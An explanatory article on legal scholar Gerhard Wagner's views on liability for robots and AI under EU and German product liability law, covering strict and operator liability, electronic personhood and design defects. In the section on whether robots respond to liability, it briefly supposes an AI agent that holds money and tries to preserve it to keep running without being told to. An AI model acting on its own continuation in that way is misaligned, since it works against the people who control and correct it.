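# Gerhard Wagner on liability for robots and artificial intelligence

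## Who is Gerhard Wagner, and what must liability law decide about autonomous machines?

Gerhard Wagner is a German legal scholar who works mainly on tort law, which determines when someone who harms another, outside any contract, must pay compensation. Since the late 2010s he has applied it to autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs whose software partly determines how they behave as they act. He often calls them "robots". When such a system injures somebody, its owner or operator may have done nothing, and lawyers disagree about who should pay. Wagner argues that whoever controls the risk should be liable, and that for most autonomous systems this is the manufacturer.

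Gerhard Wagner has held a chair in private law, business law and the economic analysis of law at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin since 2013. His faculty page, *Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*, also lists a visiting professorship at the University of Chicago Law School, long a centre of law and economics. Scholars in that tradition ask how a legal rule will affect people's behaviour and whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Wagner takes the same approach to robots, and he heads one discussion of whether a machine could itself be liable "A Legal, not a Philosophical Question".

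Wagner developed the argument in a 2018 talk, "Robot Liability". His short summary for an Oxford law blog, also titled *Robot Liability* (Wagner 2018), advised policy makers to concentrate on product liability and set aside legal personality for robots. The full chapter appeared in 2019, as did "Robot, Inc.", a longer treatment of the personality question. Both reappear in *Law by Algorithm* (2021), a collection he wrote with Horst Eidenmüller, who teaches commercial law at Oxford. In the preface, they observe that debate about regulating AI and the big technology companies focuses on data protection and antitrust, and they make a case for the neglected tools of private law.

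From then on, Wagner's writing follows the legislation. "Liability Rules for the Digital Age" (2022), in the *Journal of European Tort Law*, reviews two proposals by the European Commission. "Next Generation EU Product Liability" (2024), in the same journal, examines the product liability law that resulted from one of them, and "EU-Produkthaftung 2.0" (2025) discusses much of the same material for German insurance lawyers. In 2025 he joined a project group on civil liability for AI at the American Law Institute, a private body whose restatements of the law American courts often follow. In April 2026 he advised the legal affairs committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, on a bill to carry out the new EU rules. His written opinion, "Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts" (2026), takes its title from the bill.

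### A self-driving car hits a pedestrian

Suppose a self-driving car misreads a crossing at dusk, hits a pedestrian and breaks her leg. The only person on board was reading a newspaper, as the car's design allowed. The pedestrian has hospital bills and has lost several months' wages. Whom can she sue?

Under fault-based liability she can sue anyone who harmed her carelessly or on purpose. The AI and Robot Law Research Centre's *Liability issues in the context of robotics, automation and ai*, an introduction from the University of Würzburg, includes the manufacturer if it could have foreseen that using the machine would injure people. She might also sue the car's owner if he ignored a software update, or a workshop that fitted a camera badly. But she has to show what the defendant did wrong. This is often simple with a human driver, who may have been speeding or looking at his phone. Here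 nobody in the car did anything careless, and any mistake by the manufacturer would be hard to find among years of engineering decisions.

Strict liability applies whether or not the injurer was careless. Legislators usually attach it to particular sources of danger, and in his 2026 opinion Wagner cites two standard German examples, the liability of people who keep animals and of those who keep motor vehicles. Under the German vehicle rule, the pedestrian can claim from the car's keeper, and in practice from the keeper's compulsory insurer, even if nobody made a mistake and no human was steering. In a country without such a rule, she has to prove fault.

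Product liability is the liability of manufacturers, and some sellers and importers, for harm that defective products cause. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public may expect. The pedestrian need not show that an engineer was careless, but she must show that the car was defective and that the defect caused her injury. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can claim against the importer. EU law presents this liability as strict, but Wagner thinks it is much less strict than it looks because of what courts examine when they decide whether a product is defective.

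Germany has two kinds of product liability, which Wagner (2019) described in *Wer trägt die Verantwortung?*, a talk on care robots to the German Ethics Council. One is based on fault, and judges developed it from the general tort provision of the Civil Code. The other is harmonised and implements EU law. Under fault-based liability, manufacturers have a duty of care not to market products that endanger users or bystanders more than is unavoidable. This liability goes back to a 1968 decision about fowl plague and still matters where the EU rules do not apply.

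Several of these parties may be liable at once. Wagner explains in his opinion on the German bill that a victim may then demand the whole sum from any one of them, and the one who pays can recover shares from the others. It may therefore matter little to the pedestrian whether the keeper's insurer or the manufacturer pays her, but it matters a great deal to the insurer and the manufacturer. Wagner focuses on how liability is allocated between those two. Some reformers have proposed that the car itself could also be a defendant, as an "ePerson" with legal personality and its own assets.

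Which rules apply also depends on the country. National tort law is the default and covers everyone, including drivers, keepers, workshops and manufacturers. EU law has harmonised mainly the liability of manufacturers. If the same car hits someone in Lyon instead of Leipzig, the claim against the manufacturer follows largely the same rules, while the claim against the keeper follows French traffic law. The EU's first product liability law, the 1985 Directive, was also its first legislation on liability outside contract. Wagner notes that it remained an outlier for a long time, until the EU added provisions such as the damages article in its data protection law. Around 2020, a common European regime for accidents with autonomous vehicles was a real possibility. In Wagner's account, it might have followed from a European Parliament proposal to make operators strictly liable, which the Commission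 chose not to pursue.

Even in claims against manufacturers, the harmonised law covers only harm to life, health, privately used property and, since the reform, privately used data. If the same car had rammed a delivery firm's van, the firm would have to rely on national law.

### What liability is for

Wagner accepts that making someone pay the pedestrian serves to compensate her, but he considers that purpose insufficient. It explains why she should receive money without telling a court or a legislator who should pay. Her health insurer could pay the hospital, an accident policy could replace her wages, and a public fund could do both, probably faster than a lawsuit. If compensation were all that mattered, tort law would be a needlessly expensive way to provide it.

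European product liability nevertheless grew out of a theory close to this one. Wagner traces it to Roger Traynor, a judge of the California Supreme Court, who argued in a 1944 case against a Coca-Cola bottler that harm from defective products is a heavy burden for the consumer, while the manufacturer can insure against it and add the premium to the price. The loss is then, in Traynor's words, "distributed among the public as a cost of doing business". Hans-Claudius Taschner, the Commission official in charge of the 1985 Directive, adopted the idea and was still defending it decades later. On this view, Wagner writes, the manufacturer acts as administrator of an insurance scheme that all customers finance through higher prices. The theory justifies choosing the manufacturer because it can spread losses cheaply, but provides no reason to consider whether it could have prevented them.

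Wagner treats prevention as central to liability law. In "Robot Liability" he adopts the standard aim of the economic analysis of tort law, which is to minimise the combined costs of accidents, precautions against them, bearing risk, and administering the system. This aim goes back to the American scholar Guido Calabresi.

As a hypothetical example, a manufacturer sells 100,000 self-driving cars. Without an extra sensor for dark crossings, the fleet injures 40 pedestrians, at a cost of €200,000 each, or €8 million in total. Adding a €50 sensor to every car costs €5 million and reduces the injuries to 10, which cost €2 million, so the total falls to €7 million. A better sensor at €100 per car would reduce the injuries to 5, but the total would rise to €11 million. Because the aim is to minimize the total cost, the best outcome is the cheaper sensor with ten injured pedestrians, which many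 people find hard to accept.

Whether the manufacturer fits the sensor depends on who pays for the injuries. If health insurers pay for all of them, the sensor would cost the manufacturer €5 million and save it nothing, so it leaves the sensor out. The victims still get their money, but the cars hit four times as many people as they would with the sensor. If the manufacturer is liable, it would pay €8 million in damages without the sensor, but only €7 million for sensors and damages with it, so it fits the sensor. This is what Wagner means when he writes in 2024 that product liability should make design choices "reflect the full costs and benefits of product usage".

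The incentive works only if victims claim compensation. If half of them give up because they cannot prove what went wrong inside the software, the manufacturer pays €4 million in damages without the sensor but €6 million in total with it, so it leaves the sensor out again. Rules on evidence can therefore determine how safe the cars are.

The two remaining costs, risk-bearing and administration, favour other allocations of liability. Bearing risk is a cost because a loss of €200,000 can ruin one person, while an insurer with thousands of similar policies can easily absorb it. This is the sound part of Traynor's argument, and it supports placing liability on a defendant who has insurance or can easily buy it. Administration means paying for lawyers, software experts and courts, and these expenses can defeat an otherwise ideal allocation of liability. If each of the ten remaining claims required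 €100,000 in such expenses, they would use up the €1 million that the sensor saved.

### Should the law go easier on new technology?

Wagner rejects the argument, made by manufacturers and some politicians, that legislators should shield young technologies from part of their liability to avoid slowing innovation. Such a shield moves accident costs from the manufacturer to the people its products injure, so the victims subsidize the manufacturer. A useful technology doesn't need this subsidy. Suppose that an ordinary car causes €600 of accident costs a year and a self-driving car €200. If each carries its own costs, the self-driving car starts with an advantage of €400 a year and will win customers without help. If it caused €900 instead, a shield would let its maker sell the more dangerous car at a price that leaves out some of its accident costs.

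This reasoning assumes that the older technology also pays for the harm it causes. That is roughly true of cars, since keepers buy liability insurance for the harm that drivers do. The reasoning also leaves out benefits for which a manufacturer cannot charge. The first company to put self-driving cars on the road produces knowledge that its competitors can use, and economists accept such spillovers as a reason for public support. But they are a poor reason for an exemption from liability, which, unlike a research grant, is worth most to the company whose cars injure the most people.

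At the Bundestag hearing of 13 April 2026, even Rupert Bellinghausen, a lawyer who has worked on product liability for thirty years and only for companies, supported the principle. According to the transcript, *Wortprotokoll der 31* (2026), he saw no reason why liability for AI applications should be lighter than for conventional hardware. He objected instead to presumptions that a manufacturer can hardly rebut and to lawsuits that press companies to settle before a court has examined the facts, which he said would raise premiums and prices. Wagner's framework can accommodate much of that complaint. He wants prices to include the cost of real accidents, but buyers learn nothing about safety from a price that includes settlements of unfounded claims. Wagner's written opinion also addressed the broader objection that the new rules burden business and stifle innovation. He replied that it came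 too late, since the place to raise it had been Brussels.

### The steps in EU law

- 25 July 1985: the Council adopts Directive 85/374/EEC, the 1985 Directive, nine years after the Commission's first published draft.
- February 2017: the European Parliament passes a resolution on robotics that raises the idea of legal personality for robots.
- 20 October 2020: Parliament proposes a regulation on liability for AI, aimed mainly at operators.
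- 28 September 2022: the Commission presents two proposals, a revised Product Liability Directive and an AI Liability Directive on proving fault and causation; Kullas and Harta (2024), in *KI-Haftung*, analyse the second.
- 23 October 2024: Parliament and Council sign Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the 2024 Directive; the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the German bill, gives 18 November as its publication date.
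- By April 2026: the Commission has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, "rightly" in Wagner's opinion.
- 9 December 2026: deadline for member states to transpose the 2024 Directive into national law; the Bundestag passed the German act in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition.

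## Who should pay: the manufacturer, the user or the machine?

Railways and motor cars both changed liability law, and Wagner (2019), in *Robot, Inc*, expects digital machines to challenge it more fundamentally than either did. A person still chose the speed of a train or car and applied the brakes. When software makes those choices, the law may no longer divide responsibility correctly between the companies that supply a machine and the people who own or use it.

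### Liability follows control

Wagner argues that as control shifts from the user to the manufacturer, liability should shift too. The driver of an ordinary car decides where it goes and how fast. In a self-driving car he is a passenger, and the company that designed the software has decided in advance how the car behaves at a dim crossing. Wagner pointed out in 2018 that the whole fleet runs on identical algorithms. A manufacturer that corrects the software therefore makes every car safer, which no driver can do by learning from a near miss.

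The economic version of this argument assigns liability to the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. In the earlier example of the dusk sensor, the manufacturer could prevent 30 of 40 injuries for €50 a car. The owners cannot prevent them by paying attention, because the car does not let them steer. They could leave the car at home after sunset, but an owner who gives up journeys worth €300 to him loses six times the cost of the sensor. Wagner adds that the manufacturer may be the only party that can practically avoid the accident, in which case there are no costs to compare.

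All this assumes a closed system, in which hardware and software come as one package that the user cannot alter. Wagner concedes that matters change dramatically with unbundled products, whose parts come from different suppliers or can be changed by the user. For example, a shopkeeper might combine one company's delivery robot chassis with another's navigation software and raise the robot's speed limit. If the robot then knocks down a cyclist, one company controlled the brakes, the other the choice of route, and the shopkeeper the speed, so nobody controlled the whole robot. The cyclist may not know which of them caused the accident, and in Germany she will have to pay the other side's legal costs if she sues the wrong one. Wagner considers it unacceptable to leave her to work out who was responsible.

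Koch, Borghetti and colleagues raise a related problem in *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*. When devices constantly exchange data, it may be impractical to find a single cause among many connected ones, and lawmakers may then have to reconsider who bears the loss. For simpler combinations, such as a smart watch that needs another company's app to work, they argue that a person injured by a flaw in the app should be able to sue the maker of the watch. That company can then recover from the app's developer, with whom it usually has a contract. This remedy depends on some company having sold a finished product, and nobody sold the shopkeeper's robot as a whole.

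### What remains for users

Users would still be liable for their own carelessness. In his talk on care robots, Wagner (2019) said that German law can require a care home to start the robot up carefully, with extensive test phases and detailed instructions for residents, and then to maintain and monitor it. The standard is higher if the robot is a medical device. For example, a home that skips the tests is liable if the robot drops a resident.

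If the home did everything properly and the robot drops the resident anyway, she has difficulty holding the home liable, because German law has no rule that treats a robot's behaviour as its user's. The Civil Code has such rules for employees and company officers, and a separate one for animals, but none covers machines. Wagner rejects extending the rule on animals to robots.

Wagner does not think users of closed systems should be strictly liable. He finds fault-based liability fully adequate because it gives users a reason not to tamper with the software or misuse the device, and they can do little else to improve safety. Strict liability would make them pay for accidents they could not have prevented and relieve the manufacturers who could have prevented them. Lawmakers might correct this by letting users recover the money from manufacturers, but every accident would then lead to two disputes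 instead of one, which Wagner calls a waste of administrative costs.

Cars are a special case because their keepers are often strictly liable already. Wagner (2022) cites France and Germany as examples, and he does not want to abolish such rules. The keeper's insurer pays an injured pedestrian and then claims from the manufacturer, so the insurer rather than the pedestrian must prove the defect.

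Wagner would keep this right of recovery because without it, the cost of accidents would stay with keepers and their insurers, who cannot change the software.

Insurance premiums could also encourage manufacturers to make safer cars, but only if buyers compare them. German insurers set premiums partly by model, so a dangerous car costs more to insure. In the sensor example, injuries cost €80 a car, and the sensor would reduce that to €20. A buyer who compared total costs would pay €50 more for a car that saves him €60 in premiums. But he has to notice the difference, which is small compared with the price of a car. A recovery claim makes the manufacturer pay for injuries whether or not buyers compare premiums.

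This is consistent with the complaint about wasteful second disputes, which concerned new strict liability for users of all kinds of robots. For cars, such liability already exists, and a large insurer that has paid for dozens of accidents with the same model can investigate that model's software once and use the findings in every claim. The owner of a single robot lawnmower could never justify the expense of an investigation.

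### The case for making operators strictly liable

The European Parliament wanted to go much further. Its draft regulation of October 2020 would have made the operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. Operators of other AI systems would have had to pay unless they showed that they were not at fault. The draft covered both "frontend" operators, who decide on the use of the system and benefit from it, and "backend" operators, who continuously define its features and provide data and support.

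Many manufacturers are backend operators in this sense, but the draft left backend operators who were also producers under the product liability rules, which require the victim to prove a defect. Liability therefore did not always follow control. A company that bought a high-risk machine and used it as instructed would have faced stricter liability than the company that programmed it.

In 2022 Wagner still feared a revival of no-fault liability for operators, because the Commission's proposal for an AI Liability Directive contained a clause ordering a later review of it. He called that prospect the "worst of all possible outcomes". He thought operators were the wrong people to hold liable because they have little or no influence on what the system does, and he saw the lenient treatment of users in the Commission's own drafts as confirmation. He also thought the step unnecessary, because national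 laws already impose strict liability for technical installations and devices that carry a high risk of injury. He saw no justification for extending it to AI systems without such a risk.

Wagner's opponents include several of Europe's best-known tort and technology lawyers. In 2019 the Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies, which advised the Commission, recommended strict liability for operators of some digital technologies, particularly those that can cause significant harm in public spaces. It defined the operator as the person who controls the risk of operation and benefits from it. If there are several operators, it would hold the one with the most control liable. This is very close to Wagner's own principle. He and the group disagree on the factual question of how much a user can still do once the software has taken over.

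Gerald Spindler, a professor in Göttingen, and Philipp Hacker, who works on the regulation of AI, called for strict operator liability in response to the Commission's 2022 proposals, which they considered too weak. Herbert Zech, a Berlin specialist in the law of technology, has also defended it. In *Risiken digitaler Systeme*, Zech (2020) treats robotics, the ability to learn and networking as the current challenges digital systems pose for the law. The last two give operator liability some support, because the behaviour of a machine that learns at work or relies on other devices may depend as much on its surroundings as on its original program, and the operator chooses those surroundings.

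Another reason is that the victim can usually identify the operator, who is often local, while the manufacturer may be on another continent. Koch and colleagues also ask why a person hit by a self-driving car should find it easier to obtain compensation than a person hit by an ordinary one. They suggest that special rules for AI may matter more when whoever has paid the victim seeks to recover the money from the producer, and that this might mean rethinking the habit of sending victims to the manufacturer first. Wagner accepts that the operator's side should pay first and then recover from the producer when the machine is a car, but he objects to extending this arrangement to everything else.

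The hardest objection for Wagner is that a manufacturer can improve a machine's design but does not decide how much people use it. Even a perfectly designed car causes some accidents, and more of them the further it drives. Suppose, for illustration, that each kilometre causes one cent of accident costs. The average car drives 200,000 kilometres in its life, so a liable manufacturer adds €2,000 to the price. A taxi company that drives its car for a million kilometres causes €10,000 of harm and has paid for a fifth of it. A pensioner who drives 50,000 kilometres causes €500 of harm and has paid four times that. The taxi company will drive more than it should, and the pensioner may not buy the car. If operators were strictly liable, each would bear the accident costs of their own driving.

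Wagner replies that manufacturers can charge according to use. A car that is permanently connected to its maker can report its mileage, so the maker can charge one cent per kilometre instead of €2,000 up front. The taxi company then pays €10,000 and the pensioner €500, the same amounts as under operator liability.

This argument is convincing for connected cars and for software sold by subscription. It is less convincing for a robot lawnmower sold at a fixed price, whose maker receives no data on its use. Mileage also doesn't capture all of the risk. A delivery robot is more dangerous passing a school at eight in the morning than in an industrial estate at night, and to charge for the difference, a manufacturer would have to know where its customers send their machines and be allowed to collect that information. Where such data are missing, operator liability gives better incentives on how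 robots are used, but weaker incentives on how they are designed. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how many accidents come from bad design and how many from too much use, and nobody has those figures for most kinds of robot.

### Could the machine itself be liable?

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, under which the most sophisticated might become "electronic persons" and compensate for the damage they cause. Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter against the idea. According to *Tool or Colleague?*, they condemned it on technical, ethical and legal grounds and considered legal personality for a robot inappropriate under any model.

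Wagner also opposes the ePerson, but he thinks much of this debate is beside the point because it focuses on whether robots have intelligence, consciousness or moral standing. He sees legal personality as a tool that legislators grant for a purpose, rather than a fact about machines. A limited company has no mind, but it can own land and be sued because this is useful. Legislators could give a lawnmower the same status, and Wagner thinks they should decide by asking how it would affect accidents and victims.

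Some writers still start from the nature of the machine. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026), an American think-tank brief, calls for a basic judgement on whether AI systems are more like tools or nonhuman animals. It favours the comparison with tools and therefore recommends ordinary product liability. Wagner reaches much the same rule without having to settle that question.

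Suppose the self-driving car is an ePerson and a court orders it to pay the pedestrian. The car owns nothing, so the judgment is worthless unless somebody has given the car money. She could not sue the manufacturer or the owner instead, because legal personality makes the car itself liable and not the people behind it, just as shareholders do not pay their company's debts. Society accepts this for companies because limited liability encourages investment, and a bank that lends to a company can protect itself by demanding security. The pedestrian never agreed to deal with the car and had no chance to demand security from it.

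The shield would also remove the manufacturer's incentive to take care, and liability would not make the car more careful, because a car does not fear losing money. A company has no mind either, but the threat of damages can influence it because its managers and owners do fear losing money.

Defenders of the ePerson recognized that it would have no assets of its own, so they proposed that manufacturers or users pay into a fund for victims. Wagner compares this to the minimum capital that the law requires of some companies. He considers compulsory liability insurance more efficient. A separate fund ties up money behind each robot, whereas an insurer can cover thousands of robots with a much smaller reserve because only a few will cause accidents. If premiums reflect how dangerous each model is, insurance also restores some of the incentive to prevent accidents.

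When the robot itself is the liable party, compulsory insurance restores victims' compensation and the incentive for safe design only up to the policy limit. Suppose the compulsory cover is €1 million and an accident causes €3 million of harm. The insurer pays €1 million, the robot has no assets, and the manufacturer and owner are shielded from liability, so the victim bears the remaining €2 million. If the manufacturer could have prevented the accident for €2 million, it should have done so, since the harm was greater. But the accident costs the manufacturer and owner only €1 million, through premiums, so prevention would be a bad investment for them.

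Wagner accepts that there may be arguments for limiting what manufacturers and users have to pay, but he wants legislators to debate any limit openly and enact it as an explicit cap. Parliament proposed such a cap in its 2020 draft, which limited compensation for death and injury to €2 million. The same draft stated that AI systems have no legal personality, so within four years Parliament had dropped its own idea of legal personality for them.

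Wagner accepts that the ePerson would have one benefit, for unbundled products. The cyclist hit by the shopkeeper's delivery robot would have a single defendant, the robot, and its insurer would pay her. The insurer would then try to establish whether it could recover the money from the maker of the chassis, the programmer or the shopkeeper, and would bear the loss if it could not tell. This would help the cyclist, but most of the benefit comes from the insurance. Victims of car accidents in the EU can already claim directly from the car's insurer, although the car is not a legal person. A legislator could require the same cover from anyone who puts an unbundled robot on the street.

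### Will robots never respond to liability?

In 2019 Wagner wrote that robots will "never" respond to the incentives of liability law. This step in his argument has aged worst. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) describes AI systems as more autonomous and less predictable than ever, and some of them can plan and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. Such an agent can respond to a price on harm in the sense that, if its operator tells it each broken delivery costs €500, it can take that figure into account when choosing between a fast route and a careful one.

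Even with this correction, the conclusion holds, at least for now. The agent weighs the €500 because somebody trained or instructed it to, and a manufacturer who does not have to pay has no reason to make it do that. Damages owed by the machine therefore still work only through the people who set its goals, and it is simpler to make those people liable. This would change if an agent owned money, needed it to keep running and tried to preserve it without being told to. Even then, a claim for €3 million would do little to deter an agent with €10,000, because it could lose no more than it had.

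Alexander and colleagues base their case for AI personhood on legal coherence rather than deterrence. They distinguish fictional persons such as companies, which the law creates, from natural persons such as human beings, whose standing the law recognises because of what they are. A legal system that treats every AI system as an object may, they argue, run into contradictions once some systems become very humanlike and people want to marry them or leave them an inheritance. Wagner's argument about shields and insurance applies to fictional persons and does not rebut the view that a future machine deserves rights. The two sides hold similar views on liability, because Alexander and colleagues accept that today's difficult cases may be manageable while the law treats AI as an object.

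Gunther Teubner, a legal theorist in Frankfurt, poses a more immediate challenge. He proposes giving software agents only a limited legal capacity, under which they would not own assets or pay damages. Courts would judge an agent's decision as they judge an employee's, and if it was wrongful, the person or company that used the agent would be liable. Wagner's objections to the ePerson barely apply to this proposal, since nobody can use the machine to avoid liability and the victim has a solvent defendant. The proposal would also help the resident whom the care robot dropped through no fault of the home. If a nurse had carelessly dropped her, the home might well have had to pay, and Teubner sees no reason why it should escape liability by replacing the nurse with a machine.

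Wagner can answer that an employer selects, trains and supervises its nurses, while the buyer of a closed robot does none of this. That is a good answer for a care robot or a self-driving car, but it is weaker when a business takes a general-purpose AI agent, writes its instructions, gives it access to the company's accounts and decides which actions need a human's approval. Such a business controls much of the risk, so if liability follows control, the user should bear some of it.

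## Should manufacturers be strictly liable, and when is a self-learning product defective?

A manufacturer is liable only if the victim can show that the product was defective. Wagner argues that this requirement, which the 2024 Directive keeps, brings back much of the inquiry into carelessness that the drafters wanted to avoid. He therefore calls European product liability a hybrid of strict and fault-based liability. The recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a directive's aims, repeatedly call it liability without fault, but Wagner thinks its classification is up to scholars and courts, even though legislators decide what a victim has to prove.

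### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is a departure from the manufacturer's own specifications, such as a loose camera cable in one self-driving car out of thousands. A court compares that car with the blueprint, and if they differ in a way that affects safety, the car is defective. The court does not ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the mistake or prevented it with more care, so liability is close to strict.

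A design defect affects every unit, because the manufacturer built the product as planned and the plan was not safe enough. The court therefore can't use the blueprint as its standard and has to decide how safe the plan should have been. The same is true of missing warnings. Wagner reads the 2024 Directive to mean that the court should take the manufacturer's position before the accident. The court then considers which uses the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, what safety the public could expect at the time, and what better precautions would have cost. A court asks much the same questions in a negligence case, except that under product liability it judges the product rather than anyone's conduct.

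A self-driving car that misreads poorly lit crossings runs the same software as the rest of its fleet, so it does not depart from the manufacturer's design. Most failures of autonomous systems will therefore raise the question of whether the design was defective, and liability is least strict for design defects.

Wagner considers the liability of importers and sellers "truly strict". They can be liable for a defective product even if they had no part in designing or making it and had no way to inspect it. This fits badly with his principle that liability follows control. The better explanation is that a victim in Leipzig can sue an importer in Hamburg far more easily than a factory in Shenzhen.

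Hans-Claudius Taschner saw the 1985 Directive as a means of spreading losses and fiercely rejected treating product liability as liability for wrongdoing. He also argued that manufacturing defects were the main category, at least in Europe. Wagner replies that this is no longer true. Quality controls have made such defects rare, and the few cases that arise mostly settle because they are easy to prove, while a bad design can affect a whole product series. He adds that the 1985 text was a compromise in which industry accepted the label of strict liability in return for several concessions, including a definition of defect tied to the time of sale.

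Part of the dispute is about whether to call manufacturers' liability strict. Jean-Sébastien Borghetti (2023), in *Taking EU Product Liability Law Seriously*, accepts the term because a court can find a product defective without finding that anyone broke a duty. But the term does not help a victim who has to show that an algorithm should have been better.

### Weighing risk against cost

Wagner thinks courts should decide design cases with the risk-utility test. A design is defective if

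C < (p₀ − p₁) × H

Here C is the extra cost per unit of a safer design, including any loss of usefulness. The probability that a unit causes an accident is p₀ with the actual design and p₁ with the safer one, and H is the average harm per accident. The right-hand side is the accident cost that the safer design would have saved.

Suppose one in 1,000 robot lawnmowers injures somebody during its working life, and the average harm is €40,000. The expected harm is then €40 per mower. A blade guard that cuts the risk to one in 4,000 would lower this to €10, a saving of €30. If the guard costs €15, a mower without it is defective. If the guard costs €45, the mower is not defective, and a child it injures gets no compensation under product liability.

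Under fully strict liability, the manufacturer would have to pay the child in both cases. It would still fit the €15 guard and leave out the €45 one, because paying €40 in damages is cheaper than paying €45 for the guard and €10 for the remaining accidents. The two rules therefore lead to the same design here and differ only in who bears the €40. Strict liability adds that amount to the price of the mower, which buyers can compare with the price of an ordinary one, and gives the manufacturer a reason to look for a cheaper guard. Wagner's own view that manufacturers should face the full costs of accidents supports strict liability here.

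Scholars dispute whether European law contains this test, since the directives refer to the safety that people are entitled to expect. Wagner answers that ordinary people have no specific expectations about most products and that nobody is entitled to the maximum possible safety, so courts must consider cost when deciding how much safety to require. In *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product*, Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues compare thirteen European legal systems and conclude instead that the drafters of the 1985 directive chose the expectations test and rejected the alternatives based on cost or benefit.

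National courts differ on how to decide whether a product is defective. Germany's Federal Court of Justice uses the risk-utility test for design defects. In England, a High Court judge held in a 2001 case about blood infected with hepatitis C that it was irrelevant whether the harm was avoidable. Two later High Court judgments on artificial hips allowed courts to consider avoidability, cost and benefit. Austrian courts have avoided the risk-utility test, and their Supreme Court dismissed a manufacturer's argument that a warning sign would have spoiled the look of its product.

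Wagner cites France as the main exception to his reading because its highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, has refused to weigh risks against benefits for medicines. Santos Silva and colleagues describe a more limited refusal. Lower courts had held that a hepatitis B vaccine was not defective because its benefits to the community far outweighed its possible side effects. In 2012 and 2013 the Cour de cassation overturned such rulings because the judges had relied on that comparison alone. In 2018 it required a similar comparison in a case about a young woman who had died of a pulmonary embolism after taking a contraceptive pill. The leaflet mentioned the risk, but the Cour de cassation held that the lower court should also have asked whether the risk of thrombosis exceeded the pill's benefits.

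So in France a medicine is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, but it can still be defective if they don't. This favours victims more than Wagner's test, which protects the manufacturer if the benefits outweigh the risks. It also fits French legal history, since before the EU rules French courts had developed mostly strict liability for products and were open to presuming defect and causation (EU Law Analysis, 2025). Wagner's hybrid thesis therefore describes German law well but French law only in part.

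### How safe must a driving algorithm be?

For self-driving cars, the difficulty is choosing what to compare the software with. Wagner had already discussed product liability for such machines in a German article, *Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme* (Wagner 2019, first printed in December 2017). In "Robot Liability" he considers three standards, which a hypothetical fleet of 100,000 cars can illustrate. In one year the cars drive a billion kilometres and injure 200 people, while human drivers would have injured 500 over the same distance. In 60 of the 200 accidents, a careful human driver would have avoided the collision, for example when the software mistook a cyclist for a road sign.

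If courts compare the software with a careful human driver, the manufacturer is liable for those 60 accidents, even though its fleet injured 300 fewer people than human drivers would have. Wagner follows the American product liability scholar Mark Geistfeld in rejecting this standard. Software does not get drunk or tired, but it may misjudge a scene that any child would understand. A court that looks only at the accidents a human would have avoided ignores those that a human would have caused and the software avoided. The standard can also be too lenient, because in some of the other 140 accidents no human could have braked in time, but better software might have.

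Courts could instead compare the software with the best algorithm on the market. Suppose two rival fleets injured 180 and 150 people over the same distance. The fleets with 200 and 180 injuries would then be defective, and only the safest manufacturer would escape liability. If the fleet with 180 improved to 140 the next year, the previous leader's cars would become defective without having become any less safe. A newcomer that needs experience on the road to improve its software would probably never enter the market. The 2024 Directive also rules out the simplest version of this standard by providing that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

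Wagner prefers to judge whether a car is defective by the accident record of the whole fleet. A software change might make cars brake earlier for objects beside the road, which would prevent ten collisions with cyclists but cause 25 equally serious rear-end collisions. The manufacturer would be right to leave the change out because it would cause more collisions than it prevented. An injured cyclist could still show that the change would have saved her, so her case alone would suggest a defect.

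Wagner admits that this standard is hard to apply. The court needs to know how many accidents are acceptable, and 200 looks good only in comparison with the 500 caused by human drivers. If better training data costing €2 million would have reduced the injuries to 150, the manufacturer could have avoided €10 million of harm, at €200,000 per injury. Under the risk-utility test, the software would be defective even though it is much safer than a human driver. If courts accepted anything safer than human driving, the manufacturer would have no reason to buy the data. That would conflict with *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022), in which Wagner wants liability to make manufacturers improve safety continuously. The fleet record is therefore better used as evidence in the risk-utility test than as a separate test for defects.

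The figures can also be misleading. A fleet that drives mostly on motorways will look safer than one that drives in cities, and a small fleet has too few accidents to judge its safety. In this example, human drivers would injure five people on average over ten million kilometres. A fleet exactly as dangerous would, by chance, injure two or fewer about one time in eight, and a court could easily mistake it for a safe one.

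If the fleet passes, none of its 200 victims can recover damages from the manufacturer for a defective algorithm, and those without a claim against a keeper's insurer may get no compensation.

### Defects that appear after the sale

Under the 1985 Directive, courts judged a product by the safety it should have had when the manufacturer put it on the market. That made sense as long as manufacturers lost control of their products at that point. An owner might neglect or damage a car, and brakes wear out without being defective. But a manufacturer can now change a connected car's software years after selling it.

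The 2024 Directive therefore moves the test to the moment when the manufacturer gives up control. If a car sold in 2027 receives an update in 2029 that makes it misread road signs, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the car was safe when sold. It also loses this defence if the car is unsafe because it lacks a necessary safety update, as long as supplying one was within the manufacturer's control.

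Wagner argues that if manufacturers must pay damages when a missing safety update causes injury, they in effect have a duty to supply such updates. He calls it a mystery that legislators added a sentence to the recitals saying that the Directive "does not impose any obligation to provide software updates". The sentence is correct only in that an owner cannot use the Directive to demand the update itself and needs a claim under contract law to do so.

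Wagner points out that the 2024 Directive does not adopt manufacturers' wider duties under product safety law to monitor their products, collect complaints, warn users and recall dangerous units. In practice, though, a manufacturer can hardly know which updates are necessary without monitoring its products.

Self-learning products raise a further problem, because their behaviour can change without an update. The 2024 Directive requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale. A care robot might move slowly when sold, learn to move faster because residents prefer quicker help, and then knock one of them over. The manufacturer cannot rely on the robot's original speed as a defence, because its design let the robot learn to move faster. Under one of the Directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain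 liable for the harm this causes. Read literally, that is close to strict liability, but on Wagner's reading of design defects, the court would still have to ask whether a reasonable design would have limited how fast the robot could learn to move.

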